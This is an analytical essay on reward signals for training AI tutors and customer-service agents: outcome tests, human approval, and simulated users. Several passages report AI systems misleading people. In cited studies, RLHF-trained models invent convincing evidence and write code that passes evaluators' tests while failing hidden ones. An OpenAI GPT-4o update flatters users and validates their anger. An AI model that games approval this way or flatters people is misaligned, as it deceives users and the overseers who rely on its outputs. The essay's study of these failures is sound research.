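τ-bench scores the final database, so some of its scoring errors are predictable. If the customer asks for something the airline's policy forbids, the correct final database is the original one. An agent that politely explains the policy leaves it unchanged, and so does an agent that never replies. Unless the task also requires certain information in the agent's messages, both get a reward of 1, so training doesn't favor the explanation over silence.

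The opposite error occurs when a customer's problem has two good solutions and the task's author thought of only one. An agent that finds the other gets 0. This adds a little error to the final score when comparing finished agents, but during training the policy attempts the task repeatedly and learns to avoid the solution that the author overlooked.

In education, the student can also defeat the check by having a chatbot do the work. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper discussed by the education think tank FutureEd, found changes in students' online mathematics work only on problems that are easy to hand to a chatbot. The changes disappeared under supervision. A program that marks unsupervised homework may therefore be grading a chatbot's answers, and a tutor trained on those marks would get credit for answers that neither it nor the student produced.

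### Replacing a bad test with a better one

Supporters of outcome tests can accept nearly all of this, because an outcome test revealed the harm in the Turkish study. Independent graders marked the exam using a set scheme, and nobody had to judge whether GPT Base was a good tutor. Supporters can argue that a bad test should be replaced with a better one. Evaluators can test students alone if they copy, or a month later if they forget, and both are still outcome tests. Developers can also repair faulty tasks, and everyone who uses those tasks afterwards benefits.

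This is a good reply for evaluation. Training is harder because it needs thousands of scores that arrive while the policy can still learn from them. To match the 16,000 conversations in the simulated tutoring run, each of the 194 students in the Harvard experiment would have to take more than 80 lessons.

The experiment by Chung and colleagues illustrates how much time and effort it can take to measure a delayed result. Students at ten high schools in Taipei took a five-month Python course, all with the same chatbot. For half of them, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each practice problem, while the rest followed a fixed sequence from easy to hard. At the end, they took a written exam without any devices. The adaptive sequence raised exam scores by 0.15 standard deviations, which by one benchmark equals six to nine months of schooling. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 students who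 took part, excluding those who dropped out, those suspected of cheating, and some whose programme wasn't comparable.

An improvement of that size is valuable to a school and almost invisible in one student's result. Take one student at random from each group. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the two students has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, and the student with the better system scores higher with probability

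$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.15}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.54$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is barely better than tossing a coin. For the better system to come out ahead 95% of the time, each system would need about 240 students. And this is for two whole systems after five months. The differences that GRPO has to detect, between one conversation and another by the same tutor, are likely to be much smaller.

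A single exam score also reflects a lot of teaching. The Taipei course had ten modules, typically with 15 required problems each, so a student solved about 150 problems before the exam. If the exam score were the reward, a basic GRPO update would give the same advantage to every message the tutor wrote over five months.

GRPO is also harder to use with real students because it compares several attempts at the same task. A simulated student can start the same lesson eight times in exactly the same state, but a real student's first lesson changes what the student knows. The eight conversations must therefore involve eight students, and one of them may get a high reward because the student was already good at mathematics. Developers can reduce this problem by predicting each student's score from background and earlier results, then rewarding only the difference between the actual and predicted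 scores. In Taipei, such information explained about 23% of the variation in exam scores, which would reduce the 240 students per system only to about 185.

Waiting for outcomes also slows training. If every update has to wait for a five-month course to finish, 100 updates take more than 40 years. With a test two weeks after each lesson, they still take almost four years. A developer could make fewer, larger updates or keep training on old conversations, but the second option would lose one of the main advantages of outcome tests, their up-to-date scores.

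Chung and colleagues avoided the wait by using the exam only to evaluate their algorithm, never to train it. The algorithm used signals that were available immediately, chiefly a language model's estimates of how many serious attempts a student had needed and how productively the student had used the chatbot. It used these signals to estimate the student's starting level, learning speed and highest attainable level. It then simulated many possible sequences of problems and assigned the first problem in the best one.

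The same division could work for a tutor's dialogue, though with more risk. The Taipei algorithm chose among four levels of difficulty, so it had few ways to improve its quick signals without helping the student. A tutor that can write anything has many more, such as making its hints more and more explicit so that the student needs fewer attempts.

Another option is to train a model that reads a conversation and predicts the student's result a month later, then use the prediction as the reward. This removes the delay, but the predictor is a learned reward model and becomes outdated like any other. Its one advantage is that each new set of delayed results shows how wrong its predictions were.

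For now, delayed tests are more practical for choosing between rewards than as a reward themselves. A developer could train one tutor on success with the same problem, another on success with a new problem and a third on teachers' preferences, then test each tutor's students a month after the lessons. A trial with 240 students per tutor would be slightly smaller than the one in Taipei.

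## Does human approval track results any better?

Tests can reward the wrong tutor, but human approval may be no better, and its reliability depends heavily on who gives it. Suppose a tutor fluently but wrongly explains that a hammer falls faster than a feather in a vacuum because gravity pulls harder on it. A student who already believed this may click thumbs-up. A paid annotator with three minutes to compare the explanation with a clumsy but correct one may prefer the fluent one. A physics teacher with a textbook and no deadline would almost certainly reject it.

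All three judgements are human feedback, but the student, annotator and teacher can check different things. The student knows whether the conversation was pleasant and answered the question, but is new to the subject and so poorly placed to check the physics. The annotator doesn't know the student and often doesn't know the subject either. The teacher can check the physics but has to guess how the student felt. Most of the evidence against human approval concerns users and hurried annotators, while its defenders usually have experts in mind.

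### Wrong answers that people accept

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model more accurate or only more convincing. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Both tasks have answer keys, so the researchers could compare what people approved with what was correct.

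For the questions, the researchers trained two models, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. Then 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage and earned twice as much for a correct decision. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

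| Source of the training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions: Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs: two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. The last two columns cover only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in approval there shows that its mistakes had become more persuasive. The evaluators worked at least as hard on the trained model's output, using the full three minutes on the questions and spending slightly longer on its programs than on the original's. On the questions, both models invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more believable and its arguments more consistent. The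 original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

With a three-minute limit, the evaluators could only skim the passages, which average about 5,000 tokens and would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read. The answer key also came from people, three to five readers per question with no time limit. For the questions, Wen and colleagues were therefore measuring hurried human judgement against careful human judgement.

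More time may not be enough, though, because a careful judge also needs something to check the answer against. The first reward model was also trained on verdicts from people without a time limit, and the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted still rose by 24 percentage points. That model's listed inputs are the question, the options and the argument, but not the passage. If that list is complete, the model could not check whether a quotation was real.

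The programming experiment used a stand-in for human approval. There were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the answer key. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. The rule's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. But an automated check against fixed tests is a verifiable reward, so the result is as much a warning about simple tests as about human judges. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test that an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, yet evaluators could spot its faults more easily.

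Another experiment supports outcome tests more directly. When Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct answers and programs that passed every test, correctness rose and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers increased far less. On the questions, however, the arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. That might be acceptable in a system that only has to give the right answer, but a tutor also has to explain it, and a reward for correctness alone doesn't encourage good explanations.

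These models had about 7 billion parameters and are now old. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in a later experiment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback increased the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the same training increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). Neither experiment used a current leading model, so the size of the effect today is uncertain.

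### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that caused a similar problem in ChatGPT. The update made the model more sycophantic, so it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI said the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

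The new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was one likely cause of the sycophancy. OpenAI explained that such ratings can favour agreeable responses, and that the update as a whole had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. But the company didn't isolate the effect of the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and each change had looked beneficial on its own.

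Users' approval also failed as a safety check. Before the launch, a small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

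The automatic evaluations did no better. Their results were generally good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. The experts came closest to noticing the problem, although this is a single case that OpenAI reconstructed afterwards. The company has since committed to blocking launches when experts raise such concerns, even if the numbers look good.

In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on "short-term feedback". An immediate rating has the same weakness as an immediate post-test, because both come before people have experienced the consequences.

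### How users rate flattery

Experiments can show whether users reward flattery when everything else is similar. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. People whose chatbot endorsed their actions rated its responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to use it again. They also felt about 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

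The researchers heard only one side of each conflict, so some of these people may have been in the right. But two further experiments used fictional versions of disputes in which an online community had judged the person to be in the wrong, and the effects on judgement were larger in those experiments. A bigger limitation is that no experiment included a neutral chatbot. The results show that people prefer endorsement to disapproval, but a developer comparing two replies from the same model would usually see a smaller difference between them.

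Cheng and colleagues also varied the chatbot's tone. A warm, human-like style did not significantly change how much flattery affected people's judgement, so a tutor that sounds neutral could still mislead a student by agreeing too readily. Participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair", and people can't easily give a chatbot a lower rating for bias they haven't noticed.

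But more flattery doesn't always earn higher ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told one to be objective, one to be gently agreeable and one to agree almost regardless of the facts, and gave the fourth no such instructions. They first tested each version on factual questions while a user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The objective version gave the right final answer 81.9% of the time, the uninstructed version 59.6%, and the most agreeable version 8.7%.

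In a separate experiment, 200 people discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the four versions. Satisfaction averaged 3.76 out of 5 for the objective version and 4.41 for the uninstructed version, and people also found the objective version less respectful. But the most agreeable version did not score significantly higher than the uninstructed one. If these ratings were the reward, training would discourage the version that best resisted pressure, and would do little to favour the uninstructed version over the most agreeable one, which almost always gave in.

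That conclusion calls for caution because the accuracy scores and the ratings come from different tasks. Nobody in the experiment knowingly preferred a false answer. The objective version may have been cold despite its instructions to be respectful, in which case users were right to complain. Naveed and Fain also had 198 other people revise two emails with feedback from one of the versions. Users of the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for users of the gently agreeable one, but a language model that graded the final emails found no clear difference in quality. The tasks were fairly easy, so blunter feedback might still improve harder writing.

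Some users notice flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who felt that constant validation made ChatGPT's feedback meaningless, and others who said it improved their mental health. For emotional support, feeling validated may be part of the result, so a high rating isn't necessarily a mistake. But a developer can't tell from an average rating which users the validation helped.

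Ratings from ordinary use show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for conversations that might leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the model, for example by repeatedly asking for romantic messages to send word for word. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a thumbs-up more often than average.

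Users gave fewer thumbs-up than average when the conversation showed that they had acted against their own values on the model's advice, and these conversations often contained expressions of regret. One user said of a message the model had written, "it wasn't me". But conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs still received more thumbs-up than average. People can mark down a harm when they recognise it, but someone who has just accepted a false belief doesn't know it is false.

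This evidence is observational, and the same users might have rated a more careful reply just as highly. Severe cases were also rare. In a separate sample of ordinary use, the most common type appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. A reward that slightly favours them could still matter, because training applies that preference over many conversations.

Developers can filter out some of this bias before it reaches the policy. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite a harmful answer, then selected the replies the reward model scored highest. This barely changed how often the replies encouraged unhealthy reliance, so the reward model did not reproduce the users' apparent preference for such replies, but it did not correct for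 it either.

### Feeling that you have learned

A learner's rating can mislead even when no AI is involved. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of teaching introductory physics at Harvard. In the active class, students worked on problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solution. In the lecture, the instructor solved the same problems while students listened and filled in the same handouts.

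The researchers randomly divided the students into two groups. One group had an active class on forces in balance and then a lecture on fluids, while the other had the lecture first and the active class second. After each class, the students rated how much they felt they had learned, then took a test of 12 multiple-choice questions. The instructors had not seen the test, and its author had not seen the teaching materials.

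Across 149 students, active teaching produced test scores 0.46 standard deviations higher than lectures did, but students' ratings of how much they had learned were 0.56 standard deviations lower. If both measures follow bell curves, a random student from the active class would outscore a random student from the lecture about 63% of the time, while the lecture student would report learning more about 65% of the time. A reward based on the ratings would therefore favour lectures about as strongly as a reward based on the test would favour active teaching.

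The students seem to have mistaken a smooth explanation for their own understanding. Of the 17 interviewed, 15 described the active classes as disjointed compared with the lecture, and 14 mentioned frustration or confusion. Students who knew more physics beforehand judged their own learning somewhat more accurately. The students who most need a tutor are therefore likely to be the worst at rating one. A language model can also produce smooth explanations, so a policy trained on such ratings could easily raise its score without teaching more.

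Ratings don't always favour the less effective method. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, another randomised comparison in which students tried both methods, found that medical students felt they learned more from the active sessions. They already had degrees and a year of medical training, which may have helped them judge. However, *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group work felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little of it.

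Students can also learn to interpret their frustration differently. In a later course, an instructor spent 20 minutes near the start explaining why active classes feel harder than lectures. By the end of the semester, more than 65% of the students reported feeling more positive about how effective active classes were. Deslauriers and colleagues didn't test whether this made the ratings more accurate.

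The Harvard result is a problem for Silver and Sutton's standard, which counts a learner's report after a lesson as a grounded reward. The physics students had experienced the lesson and still misjudged it. A report is reliable only to the extent that the person can perceive the result. Unlike someone judging the taste of a cake they have eaten, a student leaving a class can't directly perceive how much they will be able to do alone.

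### Experts, and complaints

Defenders of human approval can accept these findings and answer that nobody should train a tutor on its students' satisfaction. Experts with time and reference material make fewer of the mistakes that hurried evaluators make, and the answer key in Wen and colleagues' reading task depended on this kind of judgement. *EuroExec* (2026), which tested language models on decisions that European executives face, concludes that human evaluation is the best way to assess open-ended work. It also acknowledges that a new group of evaluators would give different scores, and that the original experts may not be available when the next model appears.

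An expert who reads a tutoring transcript can check that the tutor's algebra is correct and its questions are sensible, but it is harder to predict whether the student will be able to solve a similar problem next month. To measure how accurate such predictions are, researchers would need expert ratings and later test results for the same lessons. Only 10 of the 88 AI tutor studies audited by Adak and colleagues measured learning by real people, so at most 10 could have made that comparison. The LearnLM trial in British schools is encouraging, but it tested only one AI tutor that experts had preferred, so it can't show whether students would have learned more from a tutor with higher expert ratings.

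Human approval is better suited to judging the parts of a conversation that a test of the final result ignores. For example, one customer-service agent might rebook a flight in three messages, while another takes fifteen, insults the customer and falsely claims that no cheaper flight is available. If both make the same final booking, a database check gives them both full marks. The customer would notice the insult and the wasted time, but probably not the lie. An expert with access to the airline's fares would catch the lie as well.

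Complaints may therefore be more useful than praise. Even after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI considers a thumbs-down a sign that something has usually gone wrong, while a thumbs-up can follow either good help or flattery. A developer could use complaints to choose which conversations experts read, and give the policy no reward for a thumbs-up. An expert would still have to judge each complaint, because a student may click thumbs-down either when a tutor is rude or when it rightly refuses to give the answer.

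## How closely simulated users and students resemble real ones

Most of the training experiments described so far used simulated users, whether a program or a judge scored the conversations. A simulator can resemble people in how it behaves before getting help, for example by making the mistakes real students make and writing messages as short as theirs. It can also resemble them in how it reacts to help, so that a hint that confuses most twelve-year-olds also confuses the simulated student.

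Realistic reactions matter more for training because GRPO compares conversations that start from the same point. Suppose a tutor can either explain a step or ask a question about it. These invented solve rates show how two simulators might respond:

| | Without help | After an explanation | After a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real student | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Simulator that knows too much at the start | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
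| Simulator that reacts wrongly to help | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels out the extra knowledge of the simulator that starts out knowing too much, so training favours asking the question, as it would with the real student. The simulator that reacts wrongly to the lesson trains the tutor to explain instead, even though it matches the real student exactly beforehand.

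How a simulated student behaves before it gets help still matters, because a tutor can't practise clearing up a confusion that the student never has. This behaviour is also much easier to check than how the student responds to help. A transcript shows how a real student replied to the hint the tutor gave, but not how the same student would have replied to a different hint.

### 451 people in the simulator's place

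For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 shop and airline tasks from τ-bench. Each person chatted with the same agent, GPT-5.2, and then filled in a survey. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, producing 495 conversations and allowing the researchers to measure how much people differ from one another. The same agent also served 31 simulators, of which 27 were general language models prompted to play the customer and four were models that their developers had fine-tuned to imitate users or behave more like people.

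The User-Sim Index (USI) summarises how closely each simulator matched the people, on a scale from 0 to 100:

$$\text{USI} = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100\,(1 - \text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}}{6}$$

$D_1$ covers style, such as politeness and message length. $D_2$ covers how much information the customer gives and when, $D_3$ covers questions and expressions of doubt, and $D_4$ covers frustration, accusations and changes of plan. Each of the four is an average of several measurements. If a measurement is $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, its score is

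$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

For example, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of about 7. People were polite in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%, which gives a score of about 48.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, across five levels of task difficulty, between the agent's success rate with the simulator and its success rate with people. Eval measures how closely the simulator's survey answers match people's.

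| Who played the customer | Style | Information | Questions and doubt | Reactions | ECE (lower is better) | Survey answers | USI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with one another | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 0.081 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 0.119 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 0.172 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 0.096 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
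| UserLM-8B (fine-tuned) | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 0.140 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.6 | 71.9 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 0.139 | 73.4 | 59.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest of the 31 simulators, almost 17 points below the human figure. Most simulators were weakest on style, but the differences also affected how tasks went. In one airline task, the agent opened the wrong booking, and the human customer became blunt, refused the changes it proposed and kept repeating "Wrong reservation". When GPT-4o played the same customer, the agent pointed out that the booking it had named was for a trip between Seattle and Dallas, not New York and Chicago. GPT-4o apologised but still asked the agent to add three bags to that booking.

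The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded more often with most of the general models than with people, so a developer who tested only with those models would overestimate the agent. All four fine-tuned simulators produced a lower success rate than people did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to difficulty in following complicated instructions, not to greater realism.

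People also often disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check. They judged 70.6% of the conversations it scored 0 as successful, and 33% of those it scored 1 as failures or only partial successes. Given the 63.6% success rate, these figures imply that customers agreed with the check in only about 53% of conversations. The check may reject a good solution, but a customer can't see the database and may not notice that a refund went to the wrong card.

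The participants were paid to play a role, and with none of their own money at stake, they may have been more patient than real customers or quicker to give up. They all lived in the United States, and 89% spoke English as their main language. A language model removed conversations in which the participant seemed careless or out of character. In a trial, this filter wrongly rejected 6 of 40 acceptable conversations, so it may have removed some realistically careless customers. τ-bench also has known faults, although they affected both people and simulators.

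For training, the most important limitation is that the index barely measures how customers react to the agent's help. Only $D_4$ comes close to measuring this, but it counts words such as "ugh" and "instead" in all the customer's messages, without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake. A simulator that became angry at random, but as often as people do, would get a perfect score for anger.

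### The users that simulators represent worst

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked which groups of people a simulator represents. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each completed four of 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, based on how many times the agent succeeded in five runs with GPT-4o as the customer.

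This selection made the agent's average success rate with the simulator exactly 50%. With American participants it was 45.2%, but the small difference between these averages combines larger errors in opposite directions. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of runs, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Chance may explain part of the first gap, since an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Chance is less likely to explain the second gap.

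The researchers also compared White Americans who speak Standard American English with Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
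| India, 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulator's average was almost right for speakers of Standard American English but about ten points too high for AAVE speakers. The agent therefore served AAVE speakers worse, which a test with the simulator would not have revealed. The difference in success between the two American groups remained after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education and experience with AI, but differences between countries were not statistically significant.

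The calibration errors for single groups are less certain. A group of about 40 people doing four tasks each has around 27 conversations at each level of difficulty. With so few, even a perfect simulator would show an average error of seven or eight points by chance. The AAVE group aged 55 and over had only 22 people.

### What simulated students get wrong

Simulated students, unlike simulated customers, have to make realistic mistakes. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, tested this with nearly 2,000 conversations between human tutors and students on Eedi, the platform used in the LearnLM trial. They gave a model each conversation up to one of the tutor's messages, had it write the student's next reply, and compared this with the student's actual reply.

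One simulated student was GPT-4.1 with nearly the same prompt that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used for theirs. Another was GPT-4.1 given a summary of how the real student behaved in the same conversation, information a simulator would not normally have. The third was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned on real students' replies and then trained with DPO to score well on the metrics.

| Comparison with the real student's reply | Prompted GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 with the summary | Fine-tuned Llama |
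|---|---|---|---|
| Same type of reply, such as an answer or a question | 50% | 51% | 68% |
| Both correct or both incorrect | 59% | 68% | 58% |
| Same mistake, when the real student made one | 2% | 19% | 5% |
| Similar change in estimated knowledge (0 to 1) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Similar meaning (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Overlap in wording (0 to 1) | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| How well the reply predicts the tutor's real next message (0 to 1) | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

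Fine-tuning made a small model much better at imitating how students talk. But none of the models could reliably reproduce a student's mistakes, even when given a summary of the conversation. Prompted models also answered correctly too often. A tutor trained with these simulated students gets little practice at diagnosing the errors real students make.

Some of the failure is unavoidable, since the same student might answer differently on another day. Three people with experience teaching mathematics also checked 190 replies and judged that the prompted model matched the student's mistake 4% of the time, the fine-tuned one 6%, and the one with the summary 24%.

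Comparing estimated knowledge comes closest to testing how students react to help. A separate model reads the dialogue and estimates the student's mastery of each skill. Scarlatos and colleagues calculate how much the real reply changes each estimate, sort the changes into five equal-sized bands, and do the same for the simulated reply. The score ranges from 1 when the real and simulated replies fall in the same band to 0 when they fall in bands at opposite ends.

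The scores of 0.81 and 0.88 are less impressive than they look, because picking bands at random would score 0.6 on average and always picking the middle band would score 0.7. The human evaluators did not check this measure, because the researchers considered it too subjective. The measure also covers only one reply at a time. The model always continues from the real conversation, so its mistakes never build up as they would over a whole simulated lesson.

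### Training on real users' messages

On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues tried to make a GPT-5-mini simulator act more like a person by prompting it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. Its politeness moved closer to the human level, but it expressed doubt about twice as often as people did, and its USI fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Fine-tuning uses records of real users instead of a description of them. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model, UserLM, on about 344,000 ChatGPT conversations to write the user's messages instead of the assistant's. The model receives only a general statement of what the user wants, so it has to decide how to phrase the request and what to reveal first. It also learns when to end the conversation.

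UserLM's opening messages were about as varied as real users'. When the researchers compared pairs of messages, 94.6% of the words were unique, against 94.0% for people and 74.4% for GPT-4o. When UserLM replaced GPT-4o as the user in coding and mathematics conversations, the success rate of a GPT-4o assistant fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but a simulator that garbled its requests would also lower the success rate. Real users would have to attempt the same problems to show which figure is closer to the assistant's success rate with people.

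### Training a simulator to pass for a person

Fine-tuning on records tends to make a simulator repeat the most common replies. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, counter this with a discriminator that learns to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones. Their data come from Ash, a mental health chatbot made by the company Slingshot AI. The discriminator reads a session and estimates after each of the user's messages the probability $p_t$ that the session is real. A message's reward is the change it makes to the log-odds:

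$$r_t = \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} - \log\frac{p_{t-1}}{1-p_{t-1}}$$

A message that raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.7 gets a reward of about 0.85, and one that lowers it from 0.5 to 0.3 gets about -0.85. For the messages with the highest and lowest rewards, the simulator writes eight alternatives, and DPO trains it to prefer the convincing ones. The researchers then train a new discriminator on the improved simulator and repeat the process.

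After three rounds, development team members shown a real and a simulated session side by side identified the real one 55% of the time, down from 67%. They knew the simulators' quirks, which made this a demanding test. The discriminator did better than the people. After ten turns, its predictions still had a correlation of 0.34 with the truth, down from 0.80.

Zhu and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to measuring reactions. They measured how often messages from each of 14 versions of the chatbot had problems, such as dismissing the user's feelings, with real and with simulated users. The correlation between the two sets of rates was 0.53 for the simulator before adversarial training and 0.82 after two rounds. Sounding human is not enough to produce a high correlation, because the problems must also be more frequent with the same chatbots that have more problems with real users.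 With only 14 chatbots, though, the 95% interval around 0.82 runs from about 0.5 to 0.94. The test also relied on GPT-5 to identify the problems.

Turing-RL, from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, gives the job of the discriminator to a judge model. The judge sees a particular user's earlier messages, the real next reply and a simulated one. It then gives a score $s$ from 1, meaning that the real reply is clearly the human one, to 7, meaning that the simulated reply looks more human. The reward is

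$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

The cap at 5 stops the simulator from earning more by looking more human than the human, which had happened in early experiments.

Wang and colleagues then asked 360 people to pick the real user's reply from the two. In chats with AI systems, they picked the simulated reply 57% of the time, compared with 49% for a simulator that had only been fine-tuned. In Reddit discussions, the figures were 50% and 41%. A perfect imitation would get 50%, so 57% means the simulated replies were slightly more convincing than real ones. In one example, the real user changes the subject, while every model stays on the previous topic. People may expect a reply to follow from the last message, and a simulator trained to meet that expectation would respond to a tutor's hints more dependably than students do.

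### Giving a simulated student a history

A general model of students can't capture one student's particular misconceptions, such as confusing squares with doubles. Duan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Am I?*, built profiles from the records of 670 students who had answered mathematics questions and talked to tutors on the same learning platform. One model reads a student's last eight answers and last three tutoring conversations, then writes a profile covering knowledge, recent progress, misconceptions, behaviour and writing style. A second model uses the profile to write the student's replies in a new conversation.

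Both models learn from what the student really wrote. DPO trains the simulator to prefer the student's real reply to replies it generated from the profile of a student with different knowledge. GRPO trains the profile writer, with a higher reward when its profile makes the student's real replies more probable. This encourages the writer to keep the details that predict behaviour. In one case, the original profile stated that the student had no recurring misconception, while the one from the trained writer described a shaky grasp of square numbers.

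With these profiles, an 8-billion-parameter model reproduced the student's mistake 14.9% of the time, compared with 11.1% when it read the raw history instead. GPT-5.4 reproduced it 9.4% of the time with the full history in its prompt. Even with the profiles, the simulator missed about six in seven mistakes. Duan and colleagues compared single simulated replies with logged ones and left whole simulated lessons to future work.

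| Method | Records used | How researchers checked it against people | Did they test reactions to different assistants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UserLM (Naous and colleagues) | Chats with ChatGPT | Comparison with logged messages | Not against real users' reactions |
| DIAL (Zhu and colleagues) | Sessions with a mental health chatbot | Judgements by the development team; real problem rates | Yes, across 14 chatbots |
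| Turing-RL (Wang and colleagues) | Chats and Reddit threads | 360 people choosing the real reply | No |
| Profiles from history (Duan and colleagues) | Tutoring conversations and answers to questions | Comparison with logged replies | No |

DIAL provides the best evidence on whether simulated users in emotional support conversations react like real ones. No comparable test exists for tutoring. Researchers would need to give similar students different kinds of help and check whether the simulator predicts which kind works better.

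### Why a stronger model may be a worse simulator

In tests by Zhou and colleagues, language models with greater general ability were not reliably better simulators. The USI tended to rise with ability among OpenAI's models, but not reliably in the other families. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, scored 69.5.

A likely reason is that developers train models as assistants, to write complete, clear and cooperative messages, while real users often leave out details, make typing errors and lose patience. Naous and colleagues found that UserLM worked better when they started from a model without assistant training. Greater ability can also make it harder for a model to play a student, because it must sometimes respond without using an answer it could produce.

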